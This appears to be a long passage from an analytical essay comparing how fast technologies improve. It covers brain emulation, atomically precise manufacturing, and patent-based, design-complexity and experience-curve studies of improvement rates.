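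Researchers have recorded at most about half of the worm's 300 or so neurons at once, and less than a third when the worm can crawl freely. A crawling worm's head is about 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, and its body bends into loops that no program can yet follow. In one of the largest studies, researchers filmed about 60 worms for 16 minutes each and measured around 150 neurons 1.7 times a second.

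More microscopes would let researchers record more worms, but not more neurons in each worm. In mice, brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the outermost 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The record is about a million neurons measured twice a second, or two million measurements a second. Measuring all 70 million neurons 200 times a second, which is fast enough to follow their firing, would take 14 billion measurements a second. At a growth rate of 30% a year, researchers would close that 7,000-fold gap in about 33 years, but only if they found a way to image the rest of the brain. The methods used in humans are cruder still. During brain surgery, doctors have recorded up to about 100 neurons at once through a single probe, for 10 to 20 minutes.

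Researchers might avoid much of this work if they could predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure and chemistry. The 2024 model of the female fly's brain is somewhat encouraging. It took its wiring from the FlyWire map and had a single adjustable value, which set the strength of every connection. Researchers tuned that value on one feeding response, then compared 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming with experiments, and 91% were right. But biologists already understood those two circuits unusually well, and no neuron in the model fired until researchers stimulated some of them.

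Results from the worm are less encouraging. Researchers used light to activate its neurons one at a time and measured how other neurons responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that travel outside the wired connections. The worm has genes for over 300 such signalling molecules.

The best test would use a single animal whose brain researchers had both mapped and recorded. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google has recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then imaged its brain with an electron microscope. This took hundreds of attempts and, according to Schons, more than $10 million. Wiring data could also make such experiments cheaper. Only about 0.01% of the possible pairs of neurons in a fly are directly connected, so researchers who test only those pairs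 have about 10,000 times fewer interactions to measure. A map can therefore substitute for some recordings, and more computing power makes maps cheaper but not recordings.

### Large simulations with little data

Several groups have simulated enormous numbers of neurons without the data needed to make the simulations accurate. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members, but MRI can't show individual neurons. The model also gave each neuron an average of 600 connections, between a tenth and a fifth of the real number.

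The Blue Brain Project was the most determined attempt to compensate for missing data. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded it in Switzerland in 2005, long before anyone had mapped a useful amount of mammalian brain. Its researchers placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of rat cortex, connected them wherever their branches came close enough, and then removed connections until their density matched laboratory measurements. Their most recent large model has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion connections, and its activity resembles that of real tissue in several respects.

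The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a model is realistically connected only "in the statistical sense". This is a strong objection because many different sets of parameter values can produce the same overall activity, so matching some experiments does not show that the model is an emulation. Markram also launched the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. It produced useful software and brain atlases but no simulated human brain.

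Running a brain model is now the easy part of emulating small animals. According to Tom's Hardware, software engineers had a model based on the male fly map playing the video game *Doom* almost as soon as the map came out. In March 2026, Eon Systems connected a model of the female fly's brain to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. But this fly can't form a memory because the model has no rules for changing its connections with experience (Nexithon Technologies, *The Fly in the Machine*, 2026), and more processors would not supply those rules.

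### Checking Sandberg's forecast

In Sandberg's 2014 simulation, emulation arrives once its last requirement is met, so the simulation also forecast which requirement that would be. The requirements were hardware, scanning, neuroscience and a project able to pay for the computing. Each run drew at random a level of detail, centred on the electrical behaviour of parts of neurons, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Scanning took about ten years from the start of serious research, an estimate based on the Human Genome Project, while the time for neuroscience varied much more widely.

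The median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. In 20% of runs, emulation never arrived because computers never became good enough. Hardware came last in 56% of the successful runs and scanning in only 8%. With the older hardware data, scanning's share rose to 17% and neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, but the median fell only to 2059. When Sandberg instead assumed that computing would improve exponentially without limit, the median rose to 2115, because that curve followed the slow long-run trend rather than the faster growth after 2000.

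It is too early to judge the dates, but we can already judge the order of the requirements. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a shortage of experimental data limits today's models more fundamentally than hardware does. Schons estimates that about 20 graphics processors could run a mouse brain and 20,000 a human one, if each neuron were as simple as possible. Even with such simple neurons, the processors would spend most of their time moving data between memory and chips. The largest AI data centre has many times the capacity of 20,000 processors, so the computing power for a simple human-scale model already exists. Computing power, Sandberg's most common bottleneck, therefore does not seem to be the main one.

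Whether hardware is still the bottleneck depends on how much detail an emulation needs. The typical run of Sandberg's model assumed considerably more detail than the simplest neuron models have, and emulation was unlikely ever to be feasible in his model if it had to include the brain's individual proteins. Nobody knows which details matter. If experiments show that the proteins at each connection must be modeled, hardware could become the bottleneck again.

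The 8% for scanning is also less informative than it looks. Sandberg assumed that scanning was ordinary engineering and would usually succeed about a decade after someone started, and he left its cost out of the model. These choices meant that scanning would rarely come last. Neuroscience, the remaining category, combined the software for interpreting scans with the experiments on living brains. The software has since improved faster than any other stage, and the experiments are now the hardest part. In 2014, the question of whether neuroscience was scalable therefore needed separate answers for the software and the experiments.

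Sandberg pointed out that the bottleneck affects how much warning people will get. If hardware comes last, researchers will emulate small animals first and then wait for computers powerful enough for a human brain. If neuroscience comes last, success could come suddenly after decades of little apparent progress, and by then there might be enough computing power to run a great many copies at once. The worm's nervous system was mapped forty years ago and there is still no good model of it, which fits the second pattern.

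## What has held back atomically precise manufacturing?

People who want to build objects atom by atom cannot buy equipment that would scale up their work in the way that buying more microscopes lets a laboratory image a brain faster. Their best instrument is a probe that adds or removes an atom or two at a time, and even a million of these probes would take years to build a grain of dust.

### Drexler's proposal

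Eric Drexler first proposed atomically precise manufacturing in 1981, introduced the assembler in *Engines of Creation* (1986), and published a detailed engineering analysis in *Nanosystems* (1992). According to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, later work has favoured desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves.

In such a factory, a tiny arm would perform *mechanosynthesis*, pressing a reactive molecule against a chosen spot on a workpiece and withdrawing to leave some of the molecule's atoms behind. Conveyors would carry the finished pieces to larger arms, which would join them into bigger pieces, and so on. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, quotes Drexler's estimate that if every machine joined a thousand pieces, ten levels of assembly would lead from molecules to a car. The arms would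 be fast because they were small. Drexler reasoned that a part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often.

The performance figures in *Nanosystems* imply a huge number of arms. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each arm places a million atoms a second, a factory needs about 5 × 10¹⁵ arms to place them in 10,000 seconds. Nobody could make that many one by one, so the arms would have to make more arms. One arm would become that many after about 52 doublings. If an arm contained a billion atoms, it could build a copy in 17 minutes, and the 52 doublings would take about 14 hours.

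On those assumptions, no other technology would have such a scalable input. But the doubling can't start until somebody has built the first arm without using other arms. In the *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025), a collection of short articles by specialists, John Randall of Zyvex Labs expects this to take several generations of equipment. Researchers would begin with full-sized laboratory instruments, use what they learned to make microscopic assemblers and then nanoscale ones, and only at the end have vast numbers of machines built by mechanosynthesis. Amdahl's law applies because each generation has to work before the next can begin.

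### Working with one probe

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip across a surface, less than a nanometre away, and measures the tiny current between them. The tip can also move atoms, and researchers first used one to position xenon atoms on nickel in 1990. However, atoms held loosely on metal stay in place only at very low temperatures.

In the 1990s Joe Lyding's group at the University of Illinois found a way to make more durable patterns. They covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen and used current from the tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms. The bare spots react with gases that the hydrogen keeps off the rest of the surface. In 2004 Australian researchers used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal.

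A probe working this way removes about 100 atoms a second, or about 1,000 in a faster mode that loses atomic precision. A square micrometre of silicon has nearly 7 million hydrogen atoms on its surface, so clearing it at 100 a second would take 19 hours. Randall estimates more than 200 hours, using a rule of thumb that relates writing speed to resolution. Real devices take even longer. According to the roadmap, one device containing a single phosphorus atom beside a small island of them took more than two weeks of an operator's time. The operator has to recognise defects, keep repairing the tip and sometimes abandon a spoiled pattern to start again elsewhere.

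A cube of silicon a tenth of a millimetre across is just visible and contains about 5 × 10¹⁶ atoms. If a probe could add atoms as fast as it removes hydrogen, which is a generous assumption, it would need 16 million years to build that cube. A million probes would need 16 years. Even one of Drexler's arms, at a million atoms a second, would take 1,600 years.

In the roadmap, James Owen, Emma Fowler and Reza Moheimani propose using many tips at once, each mounted on a small silicon actuator that could scan about ten times faster than today's equipment. They would begin with modules of perhaps four or nine tips. Every tip would need its own control loop, a supply of around 100 volts and software to check the pattern before and after writing.

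Removing hydrogen only prepares a surface for building, which requires adding atoms. CBN Nano Technologies has made the clearest recent progress on this. Its researchers first had to deal with the microscope's tip, because nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of an ordinary tip are arranged, which makes reactions hard to repeat. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) describe reversing the usual setup by scattering tall molecules over a silicon surface and using a flat silicon chip as the probe. Each molecule images the chip and can also react with it, so the molecules act as the tools and the chip as the workpiece. In 27 of 28 trials, a molecule removed a chosen hydrogen atom through mechanical contact alone, at zero voltage.

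The company used the same method to build the carbon structures it reported in 2026. To add two carbon atoms, the researchers bring a molecule towards the chip in steps of 50 picometres (less than half the length of a carbon pair) and take an image after each step until something changes. The molecule is then used up, and they move to another. Cowie and colleagues placed a first pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. They could also attach a second pair to make a four-carbon chain, but when they built two such chains side by side, the last step worked only 84% of the time.

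Those success rates are high for chemistry but low for manufacturing. If each step works 93% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a ten-step structure comes out right about half the time and a hundred-step structure about once in 1,400 attempts.

### Assembly in a test tube

Chemists can already build billions of precise structures at once by letting molecules assemble themselves. In *DNA origami*, which Paul Rothemund introduced in 2006, about 200 short strands of DNA fold a long one into a chosen shape, because each short strand sticks only to matching sequences. A tenth of a millilitre of solution, at a concentration of a billionth of a mole per litre, contains about 60 billion copies of the shape. Each copy has roughly 450,000 atoms, so if the folding takes a day, about 300 billion atoms are assembled per second.

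Proteins offer more variety. The bacterial ribosome, which has about 55 different proteins, can assemble itself in a test tube, and biochemists have modified natural motor proteins to work as parts of artificial devices. They can also design new proteins on computers, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing so. Drexler suggested starting with these methods, using self-assembly to make simple molecular machines in solution. Those machines would control reactions a little better, which would make it possible to build machines with more control.

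The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of federal nanotechnology research, explains why this approach may not be enough by itself. Simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so objects with more parts are more likely to contain a serious mistake, and those with enough parts almost always do. Cells avoid this problem with much more elaborate processes. The available materials are also limited. DNA and protein are soft and bend constantly in water, but Randall thinks a machine for placing atoms would have to position them within about a tenth of a nanometre.

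The physicist Richard Jones nevertheless thought biology was the better guide. He argued in Physics World (2004) that constant bombardment by water molecules and strong attraction between surfaces would hinder small rigid machines, but that living cells exploit both. He expected the quickest progress to come from taking cells apart and reusing their components. This approach might produce useful medicines and sensors without ever producing Drexler's factory.

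### The awkward case of chip-making

AI's most important input, the chip, is a product of nanometre-scale manufacturing, so it is too simple to say that AI pulled ahead because it deals in information while its rivals have to handle matter. Chip factories pattern matter very precisely in enormous volume using *lithography*, in which light transfers a pattern from a mask to a whole area of silicon at once. A more complicated pattern needs a more complicated mask, but the exposure takes no longer.

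Light can also remove the hydrogen, without a probe. In 2024 researchers reported doing this with extreme ultraviolet light, the kind used in the most advanced chip factories. It needs a large dose, up to 18,000 joules per square centimetre. Today's machines deliver about 6 watts to the silicon, so at that dose they would take 50 minutes to clear a square centimetre, removing about 230 billion atoms a second.

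| Method | Atoms a second | Finest control |
|---|---|---|
| One probe removing hydrogen | 100 | A single atom |
| One probe in its faster mode | 1,000 | Several rows of atoms |
| Extreme ultraviolet light removing hydrogen (calculated) | 230 billion | An area of more than 400 atoms |
| DNA origami in a tenth of a millilitre (calculated) | 300 billion | The position of a short DNA strand |
| One arm in Drexler's design (never built) | 1 million | A single molecule |

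The figure of 400 atoms is based on a spot 8 nanometres across, a resolution that extreme ultraviolet machines should soon reach, according to the roadmap. Manufacturers can use light to copy almost any flat pattern, but not to choose individual atoms. Self-assembly produces exact molecules, but only in the materials and shapes that their chemistry allows. Only the probe can put a chosen atom in a chosen place, and it does so one place at a time. So precision alone doesn't stop a technology from scaling, but atomically precise manufacturing lacks a parallel method that keeps the probe's precision.

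Chip-makers might also have reached atomic precision by continuing to shrink their patterns. In 2006 the National Research Council found no fundamental physical barrier to atomic-scale lithography, but saw "a vast gulf" between the pioneering experiments and mass production. The newest factories at the time made wires 90 nanometres wide. The council calculated that industry would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years if the smallest width halved every five years. That trend would have brought widths below 6 nanometres by now, but it has not held. Owen, Fowler and Moheimani put the practical limit of conventional lithography at around 15 nanometres.

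They also describe a way to combine the two methods. A probe would slowly write one very fine master pattern, and a factory would then stamp copies of it. The probe's slowness would matter much less because it would write each pattern only once. Zyvex Labs has shown it could make a stamp with lines as narrow as 6 nanometres. However, a stamped copy would not have every atom in the right place.

### Would the chemistry work?

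Some chemists thought that atomically precise manufacturing was impossible, which would make the supply of inputs irrelevant. The best known was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In his 2001 *Scientific American* article "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", Smalley argued that an assembler would need several "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, but that the fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and the atoms would stick to them.

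Drexler replied two years later, in an exchange of letters that Baum (2003) introduces in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. He said that his designs had never included such fingers. Like a ribosome, an assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay attached to their neighbours as they react. Smalley took the comparison with ribosomes literally. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes need water, and that nothing that works in water can make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. Drexler answered that his factories would have no enzymes, and that holding molecules in exact positions would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, an engineer could try different molecules or a different position. Smalley replied that a robot arm that pushed two molecules together would get a reaction, "but most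 of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected the list of reliable reactions to be very short.

The CBN experiments are the best test of this so far, and they favour Drexler on the main point. They take place in a vacuum, without water, enzymes or fingers. When Blue and colleagues pressed their first molecule against bare silicon, it left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom. That is close to what Smalley predicted. They then followed Drexler's advice and changed the molecule, shortening its legs and replacing its one germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened the bond that had been breaking. The new molecule removed silicon in all 163 attempts.

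Smalley may still be right that the list of reactions is short. It now includes removing hydrogen or silicon, adding carbon pairs to silicon, and lengthening a carbon chain. Nobody has used these reactions to build a moving part. Even 163 successes in a row are statistically consistent with a failure rate of about 2%, whereas Drexler expected reactions as reliable as the switches in a computer. The results all come from one company, which holds patents on the method and keeps much of its data private. Freitas and Merkle, two of the idea's longest-standing advocates, are among the co-authors.

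Jones's objection is harder to test. He accepted that Drexler's machines probably broke no physical law, but thought that random thermal motion would make close-fitting parts very difficult to build and that surfaces would stick together or rub. CBN's experiments ran at 4 or 77 degrees above absolute zero, where there is little thermal motion, and involved no sliding parts. They show that the reactions can work, but they don't show that a factory could. The National Research Council pointed out that a factory making large objects would need very few errors, very high speed and nearly perfect energy efficiency all at once.

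### Where the nanotechnology money went

Another explanation, from Drexler's supporters, is that hardly anyone funded the work. Governments spent heavily on nanotechnology, but the US programme defined the word to include research at the atomic, molecular or macromolecular level (National Research Council, *A Matter of Size*, 2006), which covers a great deal of ordinary chemistry and materials science. Jones noted in 2004 that the products on sale were stain-resistant trousers, better sun creams and reinforced tennis rackets. According to The New Atlantis (2004), politicians in Washington believed they were investing in Drexler's vision, while the industry had much more modest aims.

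The scientific dispute probably affected the funding. Smalley was a leading advocate of the national programme and worried that talk of dangerous self-copying machines would turn the public against it. Drexler complained that American progress had suffered because people believed molecular manufacturing was infeasible. The Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, which discusses an interview with Jones, notes that there was no substantial effort after 2008 to settle whether it was feasible.

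Researchers mostly place single atoms in silicon to make parts for quantum computers. Robert Butera writes in the roadmap that funders typically want a working quantum device within a limited time, so laboratories repeat established processes instead of trying new chemistry.

CBN is the main exception. The Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019) described a project worth 220 million Canadian dollars, 40 million of it public money, that was to create 469 jobs and be the first in the world to manufacture with atomic precision on a commercial scale. Seven years later, the company's researchers can place 18 carbon atoms in an X. The company may not have spent the whole budget, and much of the early work went into inventing the instrument, so this is only a rough guide to what money can buy. But it suggests that even a well-funded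 team has to solve the problems in order, by designing a molecule, testing it on one site at a time and then redesigning it.

More money in the 1990s would probably have made these experiments happen sooner. It might also have paid for more people to look for a parallel method, though nobody knows whether they would have found one. Buying more probes would have achieved little, because each probe adds only a hundred atoms a second.

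## Do technologies with scalable inputs improve faster in general?

Testing the claim more generally requires data on many technologies besides AI, brain emulation and atomically precise manufacturing. Researchers have recorded how fast dozens of technologies improve, but the main data sets don't measure how well each technology's inputs scale. Researchers have also tested several explanations for why some technologies improve faster than others, and some of these explanations are similar to the claim about inputs.

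### Measured rates

To measure an improvement rate, researchers choose a measure of performance, collect record values over several decades, and fit the curve

performance = starting performance × e^(kt)

where t is time in years and k is the improvement rate, a continuous rate like the g in the arrival formula but written as a percentage. A k of 36%, for example, means that performance rises by 43% a year.

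Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, published 398 such observations. Ten of the thirty rates show the range:

| Technology | Measure of performance | Rate a year |
|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | Bandwidth times distance, per dollar | 65% |
| MRI scanners | Resolution and speed, per dollar | 47.5% |
| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 36% |
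| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 29% |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 9.5% |
| Wind turbines | Watts per dollar | 9.2% |
| Batteries | Energy stored per kilogram | 7.0% |
| Combustion engines | Power per kilogram | 5.7% |
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 3.1% |
| Hybrid corn | Bushels per acre | 1.2% |

Of the ten fastest technologies in the full list, eight send, store or process information or turn it into images. The other two are LEDs and 3D printing. The slowest seven all deal with energy, materials or crops. This is roughly what the claim about inputs predicts, but the ranking depends partly on the choice of measure. Some measures adjust for cost and others for weight, while the one for wireless communication is speed alone. Genome sequencing also doesn't fit the pattern well, because it is laboratory work but improved almost as fast as computers did.

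### Estimating rates from patents

Most technologies have no such record of performance, so *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) estimates their improvement rates from patents. It sorts 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into technology domains, each made up of patents that share both a US class and an international class. The 1,757 domains with at least 100 patents together cover 97% of all the patents.

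The estimate depends on the *centrality* of a technology's patents. A patent is central if many chains of citations from later patents to earlier ones run through it. A technology with central patents may be getting improvements from many other fields, or supplying them. This relates to one part of the claim about inputs, that a field benefits when other industries already pay for what it uses.

Simple counts would be misleading, because citation habits differ between fields and old patents have had more time to collect citations. The researchers therefore shuffled the citations at random 1,000 times, keeping the number and age of each patent's citations the same, and measured how far its real centrality exceeded what chance would produce. They then ranked each patent against others from the same year on a scale from 0 to 1. If X is the average rank of a domain's patents, the estimated rate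 is

k = e^(6.217X − 4.974)

before a statistical correction. An average rank of 0.5 gives a rate of 15%, and 0.7 gives 54%.

The researchers fitted this formula to the thirty technologies with measured rates. Centrality accounts for 64% of the variation in those rates, according to *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data* (Triulzi, Alstott and Magee, 2020). That is impressive for a method that uses no performance data on the technology in question, but individual estimates can be far off. In Triulzi and Magee's table, which uses a closely related version of centrality, 21 of the 30 estimates are within a factor of two of the measured rate. The estimate for computers is 102%, against a measured 33%, and for genome sequencing it is 12%, against 29%. The estimated rate for solar panels is more than twice that for wind turbines, although their measured rates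 are almost equal.

Estimated improvement rates for the 1,757 domains range from 1.9% a year for devices that remove hair and wrinkles to 228.8% for software that manages computer networks. The average is 19%, and 83% of domains improve by less than 25% a year. Only 201 domains improve faster than integrated circuits, which Singh and colleagues put at 36.5% a year. (MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, which covers the published version, quotes Magee as putting that rate at 42% and gives the full range as 2% to 216%.) Of the 201 faster domains, 106 are among the 174 in computers and communications. The other 95 make up 6% of the 1,583 domains in the rest of the patent system.

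The twenty fastest domains all involve software. The slowest include candles, tool handles and clothes hangers. Some very large fields that rely on laboratory work are also slow, such as pharmaceuticals at 7.1% and enzyme reactions at 5.6%. However, the estimate for genome sequencing suggests that the method may underestimate how fast such fields improve.

The figures at the top of the range are hard to believe. At a k of 228.8%, performance rises almost tenfold every year, which would have made network software billions of times better within a decade. The fastest measured rate among the thirty technologies was 65%, yet 11 of the 50 largest domains have higher estimates, so the formula is being applied well outside the range of the data behind it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that people have rarely, if ever, measured the performance of software over long periods. It is reasonable to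 conclude that software improves faster than candles, but not to put a specific percentage on its rate of improvement.

### Does more effort help?

Patent studies give little support to the simple claim that fields with more research improve faster. Using the number of patents as a stand-in for research effort, Singh and colleagues found that 10,000 more patents were associated with an improvement rate only 4.5 percentage points higher, and that the size of a domain explained about 2% of the variation in rates. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found a correlation of 0.33 between the number of patents and the measured improvement rate across 28 technologies, which could have been due to chance. Benson noted in *Patents forecast technological change* (MIT News) that 3D printing had only 300 to 500 patents but was improving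 as fast as semiconductors, which had about 150,000.

Benson and Magee suggest that new science and inventions from everywhere are available to every field, and that fields differ mainly in how well they can use them.

This doesn't refute the claim about inputs, which concerns growth in the particular input that a field is short of. A field's total number of patents doesn't show how fast its research grew or whether that research supplied the scarce input. Singh and colleagues cite a more troublesome finding from earlier work by Magee and others, that performance has kept rising exponentially even in fields where the number of patents did not. If patents track effort, these fields improved exponentially without exponential growth in their own research. They may still have relied on exponential growth elsewhere, for example by putting cheaper chips into their products.

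Weapons production in the Second World War was closer to an experiment, because governments placed huge orders for reasons unrelated to falling costs. Singh and colleagues cite a study which found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. By that estimate, a buyer who multiplies orders can speed up progress considerably, but about half of the improvement would have happened anyway.

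### The number of interacting parts

The best-developed rival explanation is that a product improves slowly if engineers can't change one part without disrupting others. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of this idea.

In the model, a technology has several parts, each with a cost, and changing any part also changes the cost of d − 1 others. To attempt an innovation, an inventor picks a part at random and draws new random costs for it and for the parts it affects. The inventor keeps the change only if those d parts now cost less in total.

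Suppose first that there is a single part with a cost c between 0 and 1, and that every new cost in that range is equally likely. The chance that a new cost is lower is c, and the average saving when it is lower is c/2. The expected saving per attempt is therefore c²/2. As the cost falls, improvements become both rarer and smaller, and the cost ends up inversely proportional to the number of attempts. If parts interact, several new costs have to turn out low at the same time, which is much less likely. The general result is that after many attempts

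cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(dγ))

where d is the *design complexity* and γ (gamma) is the difficulty of improving a single part. With γ = 1, two values of d give very different results:

| | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost when attempts double | 50% | 21% |
| Attempts needed to cut the cost to a tenth | 10 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| Attempts needed to cut the cost to a hundredth | 100 times as many | 1 million times as many |

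The formula also relates complexity to scalable inputs. If the number of attempts grows at a continuous rate g, the cost falls at a rate of g/(dγ). For the same γ, a technology with d = 1 whose attempts grow by 30% a year improves as fast as one with d = 3 whose attempts grow 2.2-fold a year. In this model, scalability and simplicity are separate advantages whose effects multiply. A field may improve slowly because it can't run more attempts or because each attempt rarely helps.

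In real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect few. An engineer can improve a part by changing it or by changing another part that affects it, and the part improves as fast as the easier route allows. In the long run, the whole technology improves only as fast as its worst part. McNerney and colleagues simulated a design with seven parts, in which the worst had a complexity of 4 and the next worst had 2. Eventually the worst part made up most of the cost. The cost then fell in rare, large drops separated by long periods of stagnation, whereas the cost of a design with several equally bad parts fell much more smoothly.

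The model simplifies invention a good deal by assuming that inventors try things at random, learn nothing from earlier attempts, and can't redesign the product to separate its parts. Researchers also have no independent way to measure γ.

In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, Basnet and Magee (2016) tested the prediction about complexity on 27 technologies with measured rates of improvement. Complete diagrams of how parts affect one another are scarce and expensive, so they took the 100 most-cited patents for each technology and counted six words that usually signal trouble between parts: "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "fail", "disadvantage" and "overcome". As predicted, technologies whose patents used these words less often improved faster. The correlation between the rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which explains about 31% of the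 variation in rates. When they repeated the test on 20 random samples of 14 technologies, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

The word count is a crude measure. Patents for superconductors had one of the lowest counts, yet superconductors improved at only 9.5% a year. Basnet and Magee had to leave out genome sequencing because its patents contain so many chemical formulas that the count meant little. Complexity is also only one of two causes in the theory they present in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). The other is the effect of physical size on performance. For example, doubling the size of a blast furnace reduces cost by about 40%.

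There is nevertheless a good physical reason to expect information technologies to have fewer interactions between components. The engineer Daniel Whitney argued that chips process signals at very low power, so designers can isolate components from one another. Machines that carry a lot of power need closely matched parts to avoid wasting it. They also produce heat and vibration, and weight limits often force one part to do several jobs. If Whitney is right, computing would have improved faster than engines even if both industries could have multiplied their inputs equally easily.

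Neither explanation fits clothes hangers well. Hangers have few interacting parts, and manufacturers can buy as much steel and plastic as they like, but Singh and colleagues estimate that hangers improve by only 2.9% a year. This is probably because a hanger already does nearly everything people want from it, which leaves little to improve even with scalable inputs and a simple design.

### Solar panels and nuclear plants

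Energy researchers usually measure progress against production instead of time. The *experience rate* is the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time its cumulative production doubles. *Learning curves and technology assessment* (McDonald and Schrattenholzer, 2002) calls it the learning rate and uses it to compare energy technologies.

In *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (2020), Charlie Wilson, Arnulf Grubler and colleagues compared technologies that people buy in small, cheap units, such as solar panels, with those that come in large, expensive ones, such as nuclear plants. The smaller ones generally spread faster and had higher experience rates. In *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt suggested that the underlying causes are how complex a product is and how much its makers have to customise it for each site.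 Solar panels are simple and standardised, while nuclear plants are complex and builders have to adapt them to local ground conditions, suppliers and safety rules.

Unit size could matter so much because building the same capacity from smaller units takes more doublings of cumulative production. A large reactor produces about a gigawatt, and a solar panel about 400 watts at its peak, so 25 million panels have the same capacity as ten reactors. Going from the first reactor to the tenth takes 3.3 doublings, while going from the first panel to the 25 millionth takes 24.6. If the cost of both technologies fell 20% with each doubling, the tenth reactor would cost 48% as much as the first, but the last panel would cost 0.4% as much as the first. Panel makers also learn sooner, because a factory can try a new process and test the results within months, whereas a reactor takes at least several years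 to build.

The cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, but nuclear plants have often become more expensive with experience. Grubler found in 2010 that construction costs had risen over the course of France's nuclear programme, even though one state-owned utility had built 58 reactors to a few standard designs. Later researchers with better cost data found a smaller rise, and South Korea brought its costs down. A complex technology can therefore become cheaper with experience, and regulation, management and steady orders all seem to matter.

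Solar power shows a similar contrast. The price of panels has fallen enormously, but labour, permits, sales and other equipment now make up most of the price of a rooftop system in the United States. Fitting panels to a particular roof is customised work, and its cost has fallen much more slowly.

A technology with a high experience rate can still improve slowly if its cumulative production takes a long time to double. Solar's measured improvement rate of 9.5% a year corresponds to an experience rate of 20% with cumulative production doubling about every 2.3 years. If production had doubled only once a decade, the same experience rate would have given 2.2% a year. Fast improvement needs a product that benefits from repetition and an industry that can multiply its output quickly. The second condition is close to having scalable inputs.

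It is also hard to show that production causes the fall in cost, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper. *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) tested forecasts for 51 products and technologies. Forecasts based on production often gave similar results to forecasts that assumed costs fall exponentially over time, so we can't tell from a forecast's accuracy which explanation is right.

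### How far ahead can anyone extrapolate?

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies to measure how quickly forecasts go wrong. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, meaning that it falls by a typical amount each year, plus or minus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They then made forecasts from various past dates, using only the data available before each date, and compared them with what happened.

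In the simplest model of this kind, with independent shocks, the variance of a forecast made τ years ahead from m years of data is

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the forecaster's error in estimating the trend. With shocks of 10% and 20 years of data, a typical ten-year forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and a typical forty-year forecast by a factor of 3.

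Errors of that size matter little when two technologies improve at very different rates. A technology that improves by 36% a year gains 13 times as much in a decade as one that improves by 10%. But the errors are too large to confidently rank solar panels and wind turbines, which have measured rates of 9.5% and 9.2%.

In 2015, Benson and Magee used patents to predict rates for several emerging technologies over the next ten years, and published the figures in a 2016 book chapter, *Using Enhanced Patent Data for Future-Oriented Technology Analysis*. Their formula used how recent a technology's patents were and how often other patents cited them in their first three years. The ten years are now over, which allows a rough check:

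| Technology | Predicted rate | Implied gain in ten years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | 76% | 2,000-fold | No agreed measure |
| Neural-network computing | 41% | 59-fold | Chips close to the prediction lately, whole AI systems much faster |
| Brain scanning | 39% | 49-fold | Related research tools slower |
| Solar panels | 16.5% | 5-fold | About 6-fold |
| Nuclear fusion | −10% | None | Large gains in the laboratory, no power station |

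The prediction for solar panels was good. Panels from China cost roughly 60 cents a watt in 2015 and about 10 cents in 2025. The prediction for online learning can't be scored because nobody has a measure by which teaching over the internet could have become 2,000 times better. Benson and Magee explained that the negative rate for fusion only meant that progress would be very slow. There is still no fusion power station, but the National Ignition Facility in California raised its record energy yield from about 0.05 megajoules in 2018 to 3.15 in December 2022, when a shot first released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target.

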